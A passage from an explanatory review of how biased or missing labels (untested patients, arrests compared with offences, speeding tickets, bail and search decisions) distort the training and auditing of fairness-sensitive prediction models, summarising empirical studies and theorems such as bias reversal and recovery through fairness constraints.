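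| Troponin (damage to the heart) | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

For the other three tests, no difference was statistically significant at both hospitals.

These gaps are small. Matching removed about four fifths of the difference in how often patients in Boston got blood counts. The gaps matter more for the rarer tests, where matched Black patients in Boston got about 8% fewer blood cultures and 12% more troponin tests than White patients. White patients had more troponin tests in the raw records, so an analyst who looked only at those records would have been wrong about which group doctors tested more in comparable cases.

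Differences in illness that the researchers did not match on, such as patients' other diseases, could explain some of the remaining gap. Matching could also hide unfairness, because the triage score is a judgement by hospital staff, and nurses may have rated Black patients as less urgent than White patients with the same illness. The researchers repeated the analysis without the score and got similar results. The matched sample included only 16% to 19% of White patients' visits, so little can be concluded about White patients who had no close counterpart.

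The biggest limitation is that nobody knows which untested patients were ill. As Chang and colleagues point out, the gaps could mean that doctors tested one group too little or the other too much. The extra troponin tests given to Black patients might have been good care, or they might have been unnecessary.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Uneven testing becomes label bias when a developer has to label untested patients. Many developers label them "negative", in effect imputing the missing values with a very crude rule. For example, models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often define it by laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as not having it. Developers usually justify this labeling by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else, though newer algorithms try to correct for the untested ones.

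Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when this causes harm. Let y be 1 if a patient is ill and t be 1 if a doctor tests her. If the tests are accurate, the recorded label ỹ is

ỹ = t · y

so an ill patient whom nobody tests gets the label 0. The paper uses "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the share of patients tested. Such a difference can be innocent if one group is ill less often. "Undertesting" is narrower, and means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk.

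The researchers then simulated patients, so they knew who was really ill. They put equal numbers in two groups so that dataset imbalance could not affect the results. Each patient had ten measurements that together gave a risk score, and everyone with a score of 5 or more was ill. The simulated doctors tested everyone above a threshold, plus a few others at random. The researchers raised one group's threshold from 5 to 7 in steps, which left more and more of its ill patients untested. They trained one model on the recorded labels and another on the true ones, and checked how reliably each ranked ill patients above healthy ones.

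The harm depended on how the groups differed:

- **No difference.** If both groups have the same measurements, and these mean the same thing, undertesting one group creates no gap between them. The model can't tell the groups apart, so the missed diagnoses lower everyone's scores.
- **One group at higher risk.** Undertesting the higher-risk group opened a gap that widened as doctors missed more cases, because most of the ill patients were in that group. Undertesting the lower-risk group did little. The difference in ranking accuracy within the groups stayed at or below 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases.
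- **Illness that looks different.** Gaps also grew when the doctors' testing rule did not follow the pattern of illness in the undertested group. This might happen if doctors looked for men's heart attack symptoms in women.

The simulations assumed that the measurements predict illness perfectly, which real measurements don't, and they assessed only how a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients correctly and still give risk scores that are too low, which matters if a hospital treats only patients above a fixed score.

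Whether the gap in blood cultures would harm a model depends partly on which patients are at higher risk of serious infection. Nurses at both hospitals rated Black patients as less urgent on average. This would suggest that the gap does little harm, if the same symptoms mean the same thing in both groups. But that conclusion also assumes the nurses' ratings were fair.

### Arrests compared with reported offences

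American courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release before trial or on parole. These tools usually predict whether a person will be arrested again, as a proxy for whether he will commit another offence. Arrest is clearly a poor proxy for some offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for these offences at more than twice the rate. Researchers often prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

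Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that preference against a second source, the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, which lists offences known to the police whether or not an arrest followed. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the police had recorded both as Black or White.

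| Offence | Arrests per 100 offences, White offenders | Arrests per 100 offences, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

Police arrested White offenders more often than Black offenders for every offence, and by a wide margin for robbery and assault. This will surprise anyone who expects arrest records to exaggerate Black offending.

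Much of the difference comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and in and around Nashville, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in the Nashville area, so combining the two areas produces a 15-point gap between the arrest rates for Black and White offenders. Across the 16 states, the gap within a state for simple assault averaged 6 points.

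Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrests are rarer in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black people, who are the victims in most violent crimes by Black offenders. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them. If the first explanation is right, police neglect of Black victims has made Black offenders look less dangerous in the data. A tool trained on these arrests would underestimate reoffending in Memphis relative to Nashville.

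After adjusting for the circumstances of each incident, the researchers found that the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White robbery offenders than for Black ones, and 3% to 4% higher for White assault offenders. These estimates changed with the mix of incidents, and for some kinds of case the odds were higher for Black offenders, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the effect of race itself.

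The FBI's records are incomplete too. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, and some police agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The records also count most Hispanic people as White. When the police arrest nobody, the offender's recorded race comes from a victim, witness or officer, some of whom were probably guessing.

### How little error can overturn an audit

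The 2020 paper shows why such errors matter when checking a tool for fairness. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, had wrongly rated Black defendants in a Florida county as high-risk more often than White defendants. The tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were later rearrested at similar rates. The result of a standard statistical test was consistent with this claim (p = 0.49).

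Fogliato and colleagues found that this test would fail if as few as 20 White defendants had reoffended without being caught, provided all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the minimum rose to 30.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the hidden reoffenders had the score where the two groups already differed most. Failing a significance test also doesn't mean that a tool is very unfair. But the audit's conclusion depended on White reoffenders escaping notice at most slightly more often than Black reoffenders.

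The method can also show that a tool's apparent bias may come from errors in the arrest records. The researchers built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That apparent overestimate would disappear if 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of all White reoffenders, had escaped arrest. Errors of that size are plausible given how much arrest rates vary, but they could favour either group. Drug arrests may miss more White reoffenders, whereas the FBI data suggest that robbery arrests miss more Black reoffenders.

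Some of the tool's defenders also argued that error rates differed only because Black defendants were rearrested more often. To test this, the researchers supposed that White defendants had actually reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants. The gaps in error rates grew under most assumptions about which White defendants had reoffended without being recorded.

### Speeding tickets compared with phone data

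Police records can be compared with data from a source outside the police. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, used location data from the phones of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. They calculated each driver's speed from the distance between readings ten seconds apart. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines.

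The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports no discernible difference in speeding between minority and white drivers. Someone who had only the tickets would wrongly conclude that minority drivers speed more. Car insurers might well make this mistake. They typically charge more after a ticket, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, which also cautions that the study's results may not apply to other drivers or states.

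The researchers attribute the gap to animus because accident and reoffending rates did not explain it. This explanation is less certain than the gap itself, since a phone can't record everything an officer sees at the roadside. Still, the result fits the evidence on drugs and violent crime. Police records seem to exaggerate minority offending where officers go looking for offences, and may understate it where officers depend on victims to report crimes.

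### Judges on a rota

In New York City, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The court can see whether defendants miss a hearing or are arrested again only if they are free before trial. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull analysed 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013 in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). White defendants went free in 76.7% of cases and Black defendants in 69.5%. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk. The economists wanted to know how much would remain between defendants who would behave the same way if released. They call this remainder "disparate impact", after the American legal doctrine that judges a practice by its effects instead of the intent behind it.

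The study relied on the courts' rota. The 268 judges rotated through shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got at a given court in a given period. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others.

If a judge had released every defendant, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have shown the average risk in the whole population. No judge did this, though a few came close, so the economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, separately for Black and White defendants. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. In their main estimate, 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released.

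These two numbers are enough for a rough version of the calculation, using the averages that the economists published.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then missed court or were rearrested | 204 | 231 |
| Released, with no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Would not (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% |
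| Release rate among those who would not | 86.1% | 82.3% |

The last row gives an equal opportunity gap of 3.8 points, measured against an estimate of how defendants would really behave. In the hiring example, the developer could not calculate this gap because she had only the raters' marks. Weighting the last two rows by the share of defendants in each gives an overall gap of 4.7 points.

The full analysis, which adjusts for court and time, attributes 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap, or 62%, to disparate impact. The estimated share is 79% under two other ways of extending the trend. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges released White defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

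The estimate assumes that the rota was close to random. In support of this, defendants' recorded characteristics did not significantly predict how lenient a judge they got, although for Black defendants the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.10). The estimate also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, and that the trend continues in the same way up to 100%. The disparity would remain even if the trend changed somewhat, because Black defendants' true risk would have to be 51.6%, instead of 43.6%, to eliminate it.

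A harder problem is that "misconduct" includes rearrest, which depends on the police. If officers arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the method overstates those defendants' risk and probably understates the discrimination against them. The economists report that their main finding holds under other definitions of misconduct. One definition they considered counts only missed court appearances, the only misconduct that New York law allowed judges to weigh.

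### Searches and the details that officers record

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, note that the rota method needs near-random assignment and data on individual decision-makers, so researchers can't use it everywhere. For police searches, a common alternative is to compare how often searches of different racial groups succeed. If officers search Black people on weaker grounds, those searches should succeed less often.

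However, success rates can differ even when everyone faces the same rule. In the paper's example, a bank lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. One group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and the other 64%, only because more people in the first group are well above that threshold. Gaebler and Goel therefore propose inferring discrimination only if officers search a group more often and those searches find contraband less often.

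Researchers applied a combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Search success rates alone suggested discrimination against White people in a third of the agencies, but the combined test found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. The test assumes, roughly, that it is as hard to tell who is carrying contraband in one group as in another. The researchers couldn't check this directly because officers recorded many details only when they searched.

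New York's stop records contain more detail, so Jung and colleagues could estimate each pedestrian's chance of carrying a weapon. They trained a model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009 and applied it to everyone stopped in the next two years. At the same estimated risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people about 15 percentage points more often than White people. The estimates could be wrong, because nobody knows what the unfrisked people were carrying. The researchers calculated that the gap would still be at least 7.5 points if the errors were as large as those caused by deleting 20 important items from the officers' forms.

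A conventional analysis, which adjusts for everything on the form, gives a gap of only 3 to 4 points. The form includes entries such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but predict weapons poorly. Adjusting for them makes the frisks look more justified than they were, a problem known as included-variable bias. An officer who ticks the "furtive movements" box has interpreted an ambiguous gesture, and the analyst then treats that interpretation as a fact about the pedestrian. Triage scores could mislead an analyst in the same way, so it was useful to repeat the comparison of emergency patients without adjusting for them.

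## Mathematical models of learning from biased records

Real records rarely show who was actually armed or qualified. A researcher who builds a mathematical model sets these facts herself, so she can calculate exactly how a given bias affects a program that learns from the records. Her conclusions apply to real institutions only if they resemble her assumptions, so the assumptions need as much attention as the results.

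### The quality, the measurement and the decision

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three things that people often confuse when they argue about fair algorithms. The "construct space" contains the qualities a decision-maker wants to judge, the "observed space" contains measurements of those qualities, and the "decision space" contains the outcomes. For example, a college might want students with grit. It can't observe grit directly, so it admits or rejects applicants based on their questionnaire scores.

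By their definition, a procedure is fair if people who are similar in the qualities that matter receive similar decisions. The college can only check whether people with similar scores receive similar decisions. To get from one to the other, it has to assume something about the scores, and Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that researchers commonly make:

- **"What you see is what you get."** The measurements are accurate enough that two people's scores differ by about as much as the people themselves do.
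- **"We're all equal."** The groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying quality, so a large difference between their scores must come from the measurement.

The second assumption also has a moral version. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but argue that the college should ignore the difference because it comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the local school. The mathematics is the same in both versions.

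Suppose that one group averages 60 on an entrance test and another averages 50. The gap is the sum of two unknown parts:

observed gap = real gap + distortion

The 10-point gap could be entirely real, entirely distortion, or a combination, such as a real gap of 6 points and a distortion of 4, or a real gap of 15 and a distortion of −5. Testing more applicants would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is real. The developer in the hiring example had the same problem.

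The fair remedy depends on which assumption is chosen. If the test is accurate, the college should treat applicants with similar scores alike, and equalising the groups' admission rates would turn away some stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones. Equal admission rates are right if the groups are equal and the test is distorted, because treating similar scores alike would then carry the distortion into admissions. Friedler and colleagues found that most earlier research on fair algorithms had adopted one of these assumptions without stating it. A developer who aims for a demographic parity gap of zero is usually assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that her measurements are distorted.

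They also prove that a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair by their definition even when the measurements are good. Wherever the college puts its cutoff, two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it.

Friedler and colleagues treat the underlying quality as unobservable, which is truer of some qualities than others. Grit may never have a better measure than a questionnaire, but a driver's speed is easy to measure, and the Florida phone data came close to settling whether speeding tickets were accurate. Even partial evidence can help. Research on the SAT, an American college entrance test, found that its verbal questions work differently for African American students, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption for that test. This finding does not establish the second assumption, because a distorted test can exaggerate a difference that is partly real.

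### How biased searches can make a group look safer

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can be biased in the opposite direction, although many people expect it to reproduce the prejudice ("bias in, bias out"). The paper's theorem about biased searches may explain why Amsterdam's model was harder on non-Dutch applicants when the city's caseworkers had been harder on Dutch ones.

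In their model, police officers decide whether to search pedestrians for contraband. Each pedestrian has recorded characteristics X, such as age and the location of the stop, and unrecorded ones U, such as how he behaves in front of the officer. R is 1 if he is Black and 0 if he is White, and Y is 1 if he is carrying contraband. An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer also gains an extra amount τ from searching a Black person. The officer therefore searches whenever

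E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left-hand side is the probability that this person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. If c is 0.10 and τ is 0.06, the officer searches White pedestrians who are at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband and Black pedestrians who are at least 4% likely.

A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband. Because the outcomes are selective labels, she uses only data on the people whom officers searched. She has X and R but not U. Rambachan and Roth prove in their first theorem that as prejudice (τ) increases, the model's predicted risk for Black people with any given recorded characteristics falls or stays the same. The predictions for White people don't change. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

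Suppose, for example, that 200 Black pedestrians have identical recorded characteristics. Of these, 100 have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and 100 have a 5% chance, and only the officer on the spot can tell them apart. Unprejudiced officers, who search anyone whose risk is above 10%, search the first 100 and find contraband on 20, so a model trained on their records learns a risk of 20%. Prejudiced officers, whose threshold is 4%, search all 200 and find contraband on 25, so the model learns a risk of 12.5%.

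The true rate among the 200 is 12.5%. The 20% figure is too high because unprejudiced officers picked out the people who were behaving suspiciously, and the model attributes their risk to everyone who shares their age and location. The proof of the theorem splits the predicted risk in the same way:

risk among people searched = average risk + extra risk from what the officer saw

With unprejudiced officers, this is 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%. With a lower threshold, officers also search people who looked less suspicious, so the second term shrinks, and it reaches zero when they search everybody.

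Suppose the same officers also stop 200 White pedestrians with the same mix of risks and apply the 10% threshold to them. The model will estimate a 20% chance of contraband for White pedestrians and 12.5% for Black pedestrians, although the groups are equally likely to carry it. A police force that followed the model would concentrate on White pedestrians. This would not help the 100 low-risk Black pedestrians whom officers had already searched without good reason.

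The same thing can happen when prejudice leads to fewer records instead of more. Suppose that 100 Black job applicants each have an 80% chance of doing well in a job, another 100 each have a 50% chance, and their application forms look alike. An unprejudiced manager hires them all, and 130 of the 200, or 65%, do well. A prejudiced manager hires only the first 100, of whom 80% do well. A model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants more highly if the manager was prejudiced.

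Here the prejudice makes the predictions less accurate, whereas in the police example it made the predictions for Black pedestrians more accurate. Rambachan and Roth distinguish accuracy from favourability, and their theorem is about favourability.

### Two ways to get "bias in, bias out" back

Bias reversal depends on what the data scientist trains the model to predict and whose records she includes. She could instead train it to predict each person's chance of being searched. Or she could keep contraband as the label, include everyone, and label anyone officers didn't search as having no contraband. Rambachan and Roth prove that with either change, greater prejudice never lowers the predicted risk for Black people. The table shows the results of all three methods for the 200 Black pedestrians.

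| What the model predicts | Unprejudiced officers | Prejudiced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 20% | 12.5% |
| A search, among all 200 | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, among all 200, with unsearched people recorded as innocent | 10% | 12.5% |

The first and last rows describe the same searches of the same people and differ only in how the data scientist handled the missing outcomes.

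Both changes resemble real practice. Developers of hiring software often use past hiring decisions as the label. In the job example, a model trained on those decisions would put an applicant's chance at 100% if the manager was unprejudiced and 50% if he was prejudiced. Many medical models treat untested patients as not having the disease, which is the same rule as recording unsearched people as innocent.

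A firm whose records come from a very prejudiced manager may also have a financial reason to prefer a model that copies the prejudice. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared two models for screening applicants from a disadvantaged group, both trained on a prejudiced manager's records. The bias-reversing model predicts how qualified an applicant is, based on the people the manager hired. The bias-inheriting model predicts whether the manager would have hired the applicant. Jin proves that the two are equally profitable on average at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level the bias-reversing model earns more, and above it the bias-inheriting model does. This is probably because a very prejudiced manager hired only outstanding people from the group, so a model trained only on those hires overrates the group's other applicants.

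Rambachan and Roth also tried the three methods on New York's stop records from 2008 to 2013. They started with people whom officers had searched, and treated the officer's stated reasons for the stop as the information the data scientist lacks. They then deleted half of the searches in ways that imitated different levels of prejudice, so that between 80% and 95% of the remaining searches were of Black people. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model trained on searches alone put fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population, while the other two models put more there. Because the researchers simulated the prejudice according to their own theory, the results are weak evidence of how real officers behave, but they show that the effect is large enough to appear in real records with an ordinary statistical method.

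The theorem requires three conditions: outcomes are recorded only for people who were searched, officers have useful information that is missing from the records, and their prejudice takes the form of a lower threshold for searching. If the officers' extra information were worthless, they would in effect be searching 100 of the 200 at random. They would find contraband 12.5% of the time, the same rate as if they searched everyone. Under fairly mild conditions, the result still holds when officers make random errors of judgement. Rambachan and Roth say that other kinds of discrimination might overturn it, such as stereotypes or judgements that are less reliable for one group.

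They also assume that the results of searches are accurate, which rules out label bias. Officers who planted evidence on Black pedestrians or overlooked it on White ones would break this assumption. The assumption is a serious limitation for Amsterdam, where the label was a staff member's opinion. Caseworkers there saw more than the model, so the other conditions are plausible. But the theorem explains the reversal only if the investigators were more even-handed than the caseworkers.

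Removing race from the model has no effect if the remaining characteristics reveal it perfectly. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can widen or narrow as prejudice increases. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased labels

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies the label bias that Rambachan and Roth leave out. Blum and Stangl point out that when the data are wrong, the model that fits them best may be a bad one, so a fairness constraint that rules it out could help. Developers usually expect to lose some accuracy when they add such a constraint, because it excludes the best fit to their data.

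One model divides a population into an advantaged Group A and a disadvantaged Group B, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best classifier, the most accurate rule that the available information allows. The two classifiers approve the same share of their groups, and each is wrong about any given person with probability η. The data on Group A are correct, but the data on Group B can go wrong in two ways. First, some people are missing. Qualified people remain in the data with probability β₁ and unqualified people with probability β₀. Second, raters mark each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability ν.

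In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 750 are in Group A and 250 are in Group B. The best classifier approves 40% of each group and is wrong 20% of the time. The data include everyone, but raters mark half of the qualified people in Group B as unqualified.

The best classifier approves 100 people in Group B, 80 of whom are actually qualified. Because of the raters' mistakes, only 40 of the 100 are labelled "qualified". A model that only minimises errors on the recorded labels will therefore reject all 100, along with the other 150 people in Group B, since even fewer of them are labelled "qualified". The table compares this model with the alternatives.

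| Model | Errors by recorded labels | True errors | Equal opportunity gap by recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier for both groups | 225 | 200 | 0 |
| Best classifier for A, reject all of B | 205 | 260 | 73 points |
| Reject everyone | 385 | 440 | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 615 | 560 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the developer picks the second row, which has the fewest recorded errors, and rejects every qualified person in Group B. If she instead requires an equal opportunity gap of zero, she has to measure it with the biased labels because she has no others. A model that rejects all of Group B must then also reject all of Group A, which adds too many recorded errors because Group A is large and its labels are correct. She therefore picks the best classifier, which has 225 recorded errors. The constraint reduces the true error rate from 26% to 20%, even though she never learns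 which labels are wrong.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier beats rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it beats approving everyone. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. Both inequalities hold if Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, or if Group B is at most a third and η is below one quarter. This is true however many of Group B's labels are wrong, as long as some qualified people remain in the data with correct labels.

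Other remedies were less reliable in their analysis. Equalised odds, which also requires equal rates of wrongful approval, corrects for missing people but not for wrong labels. Giving more weight to Group B's positive labels can correct either problem alone but not always both together. They rejected demographic parity too broadly, using an example in which half of Group B's qualified people were missing. In the example of the 1,000 people, where nobody is missing, the best classifier approves 40% of each group, so a demographic parity constraint would also produce it.

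*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives exact conditions for demographic parity, which the example meets. It also proves that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, so if either fails, an equal opportunity constraint will not find the best classifier. The paper's version of the result holds even when the chance of error varies from person to person, up to a limit. It also extends to almost any population if the model may decline to judge uncertain cases and the best such model already satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it judges. The guarantee can fail if the bias recurs each time an institution collects new data.

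The result differs from the hiring example because Blum and Stangl assume that raters miss qualified people in Group B at random, so a model can't learn which ones they will miss. In the hiring example, the model could reproduce every mark, including the wrong ones. The gap measured by the raters' marks was therefore already zero, and requiring it to be zero would have changed nothing.

Real raters probably fall in between. A rater who marks women down for career breaks makes predictable mistakes, which a model can learn to repeat if its data include the career breaks. The assumption that errors are random matters a great deal. In the example of the 1,000 people, raters wrongly marked 55 people in Group B, some of whom the best classifier approves and some of whom it rejects. If all 55 had been among the 80 qualified people it approves, its recorded success rate in Group B would have been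 45% instead of 73%. The classifier would then have failed the equal opportunity test, and the developer would have discarded it.

One response is to limit the information from which a model can learn the raters' habits. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) base predictions on how well an application meets the criteria in a rubric, rather than on its full text. They find that this reduces label bias under plausible conditions, and tested the method on applications to a large master's programme.

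The other strong assumption is that equal shares of the two groups are qualified. This is a form of "we're all equal", and Blum and Stangl acknowledge that it isn't realistic everywhere. They suggest it suits offences that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group far more often. Drug use in the United States may be one example. The assumption would be false for jobs that require a degree if the country's colleges had turned women away. Sharma and Deshpande add that models of this type are too simple to represent historical bias faithfully.

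### What missing outcomes leave open

The police example also shows what can be inferred without assumptions about the missing outcomes. Unprejudiced officers found contraband on 20 of the 100 people they searched. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 people they didn't search might have been carrying contraband, so the rate for all 200 lies between 10% and 60%. Recording unsearched people as innocent gives 10%. Training on searches alone gives 20%, which amounts to assuming that unsearched people carry contraband at the same rate as searched ones. The true rate of 12.5% is also in the range, but it can't be determined from the data alone.

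Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, start from the same observation that, without further assumptions, any probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with the data for people whose outcomes are missing. They ask whether a regulator could still show that an organisation should replace its algorithm. This question arises in American employment law because a selection practice with a disparate impact is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

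Liu and colleagues' method fills in the missing outcomes in the existing algorithm's favour, by assuming that its decision was correct in every unknown case. They prove that if another algorithm still does better, there is a single alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups without increasing the demographic parity gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. This alternative doesn't need data on group membership.

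The method can show that an algorithm is poor, but it can't show that one is good. Passing shows only that the algorithm would do well under some way of filling in the missing labels. The proof also requires some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of person. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a low credit score has no such outcomes for that group. The proof measures fairness by demographic parity, which doesn't depend on the missing labels.

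Equal opportunity depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that if a bank measures the equal opportunity gap only among applicants it accepted, the result is always zero. This result is meaningless because everyone in that sample was accepted, so the share of good borrowers accepted is 100% in every group.

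The bank could use a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is a form of missing-value imputation. Valdrighi and colleagues calculate how errors in those predictions affect the measured gap between two groups in the ability to repay:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and ε is the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among the rejected. Even if ε is the same for both groups, imputation can hide a difference between them when their rejection rates differ. Suppose the bank rejects 60% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 0, and ε is 10 percentage points for both. Imputation then raises Group 1's estimated repayment rate by 6 points and Group 0's by 2. If Group 1's true rate is 4 points lower than Group 0's, the filled-in data will show no gap.

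To limit this error, the bank has to learn something about the people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues can bound the error if every type of applicant the bank now rejects had some chance of acceptance in the past. They therefore built an algorithm that accepts some riskier applicants, and tested it in a simulated lending market where repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Four existing algorithms, three of them designed to limit unfairness or satisfy constraints, had average equal opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 3 points for the new one. But the new algorithm was much less profitable than one designed only to maximize profit. Starting from 1,000 units of money, it finished with 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the other. In a simulation of school admissions with a different measure of fairness, no algorithm met the target of 5 points,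 including one with access to the missing outcomes.

Many banks reject every applicant who scores below a strict cutoff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when such a bank keeps retraining its model on the people it accepts. In the paper's example, all applicants would repay, but they come in two types, and the bank begins by accepting only the type that makes up 10% of the population. The model has a single weight, which raises the score of the accepted type and lowers the score of the other, so every repayment pushes the weight up. The weight ends at the highest value allowed, which gives the remaining 90% the lowest score the model can assign them. If the model had been trained on everyone's outcomes, the weight would have gone to zero. The model is deliberately crude, and a more flexible one might not fail so badly,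 but the example shows that retraining on accepted applicants is not guaranteed to correct a model's errors about the people it rejects.

Their alternative is to set a range for each rejected person's probability of repaying and train the model against the worst case within it. Each round of retraining then produces a result within a fixed distance of the one complete data would have produced. This maximum error is proportional to the share of people rejected multiplied by the average width of their ranges. A bank that can narrow each range to half of the possible values therefore has half the maximum error of a bank that rejects the same share of applicants but knows nothing about them. In a simulated lending market, the method closely matched retraining with complete data.

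A narrow range is hard to justify. Liu and colleagues show that the missing outcomes stop being a problem if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcomes whether or not officials selected them, and if each of them had some chance of selection. A lottery among similar applicants would ensure both conditions. The first condition fails when officials act on "soft information", such as an impression from an interview, that predicts the outcome but isn't in the records. Such information also causes bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's model, and no one can tell from the recorded data alone how much of it there was.

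After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions can prevent anyone from ever learning whether a patient would have recovered, even from future data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to test models that predict recovery in these circumstances. The researchers use standard measures for patients whose outcomes are certain, and for the rest they compare the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is annotator imputation, but the researchers treat the guesses as imperfect and keep them separate from the observed outcomes.

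## Experiments that remove groups or corrupt labels

Blum and Stangl could calculate the effect of biased labels because they specified how the labels would be wrong. Researchers can do something similar with real data by altering the training records in a known way, training a model on them, and testing it on unaltered records. Removing some of a group's records simulates dataset imbalance, and changing the group's labels simulates label bias.

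### Removing people or flipping their labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of removing groups and corrupting labels on seven datasets that are popular in fairness research. In the five tabular datasets, the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 (Adult, from the 1994 US census), who has a job (Folktables, also from census data), who is a good credit risk (German), which American communities have little violent crime (Crime), and who will not reoffend (Compas, from records that ProPublica collected). The other two datasets contain medical images. One has chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled by disease, and the other, Fitzpatrick17k, has photographs of skin conditions, which the model classifies as tumours or not.

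In some runs, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others, they kept the whole group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. A positive label could bring a benefit, such as a loan or medical attention. They repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap on unaltered test data, where 0.08 means 8 percentage points. The figures for the five tabular datasets come from logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

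| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | No change | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (unmarried or divorced) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas (African American) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (not white) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
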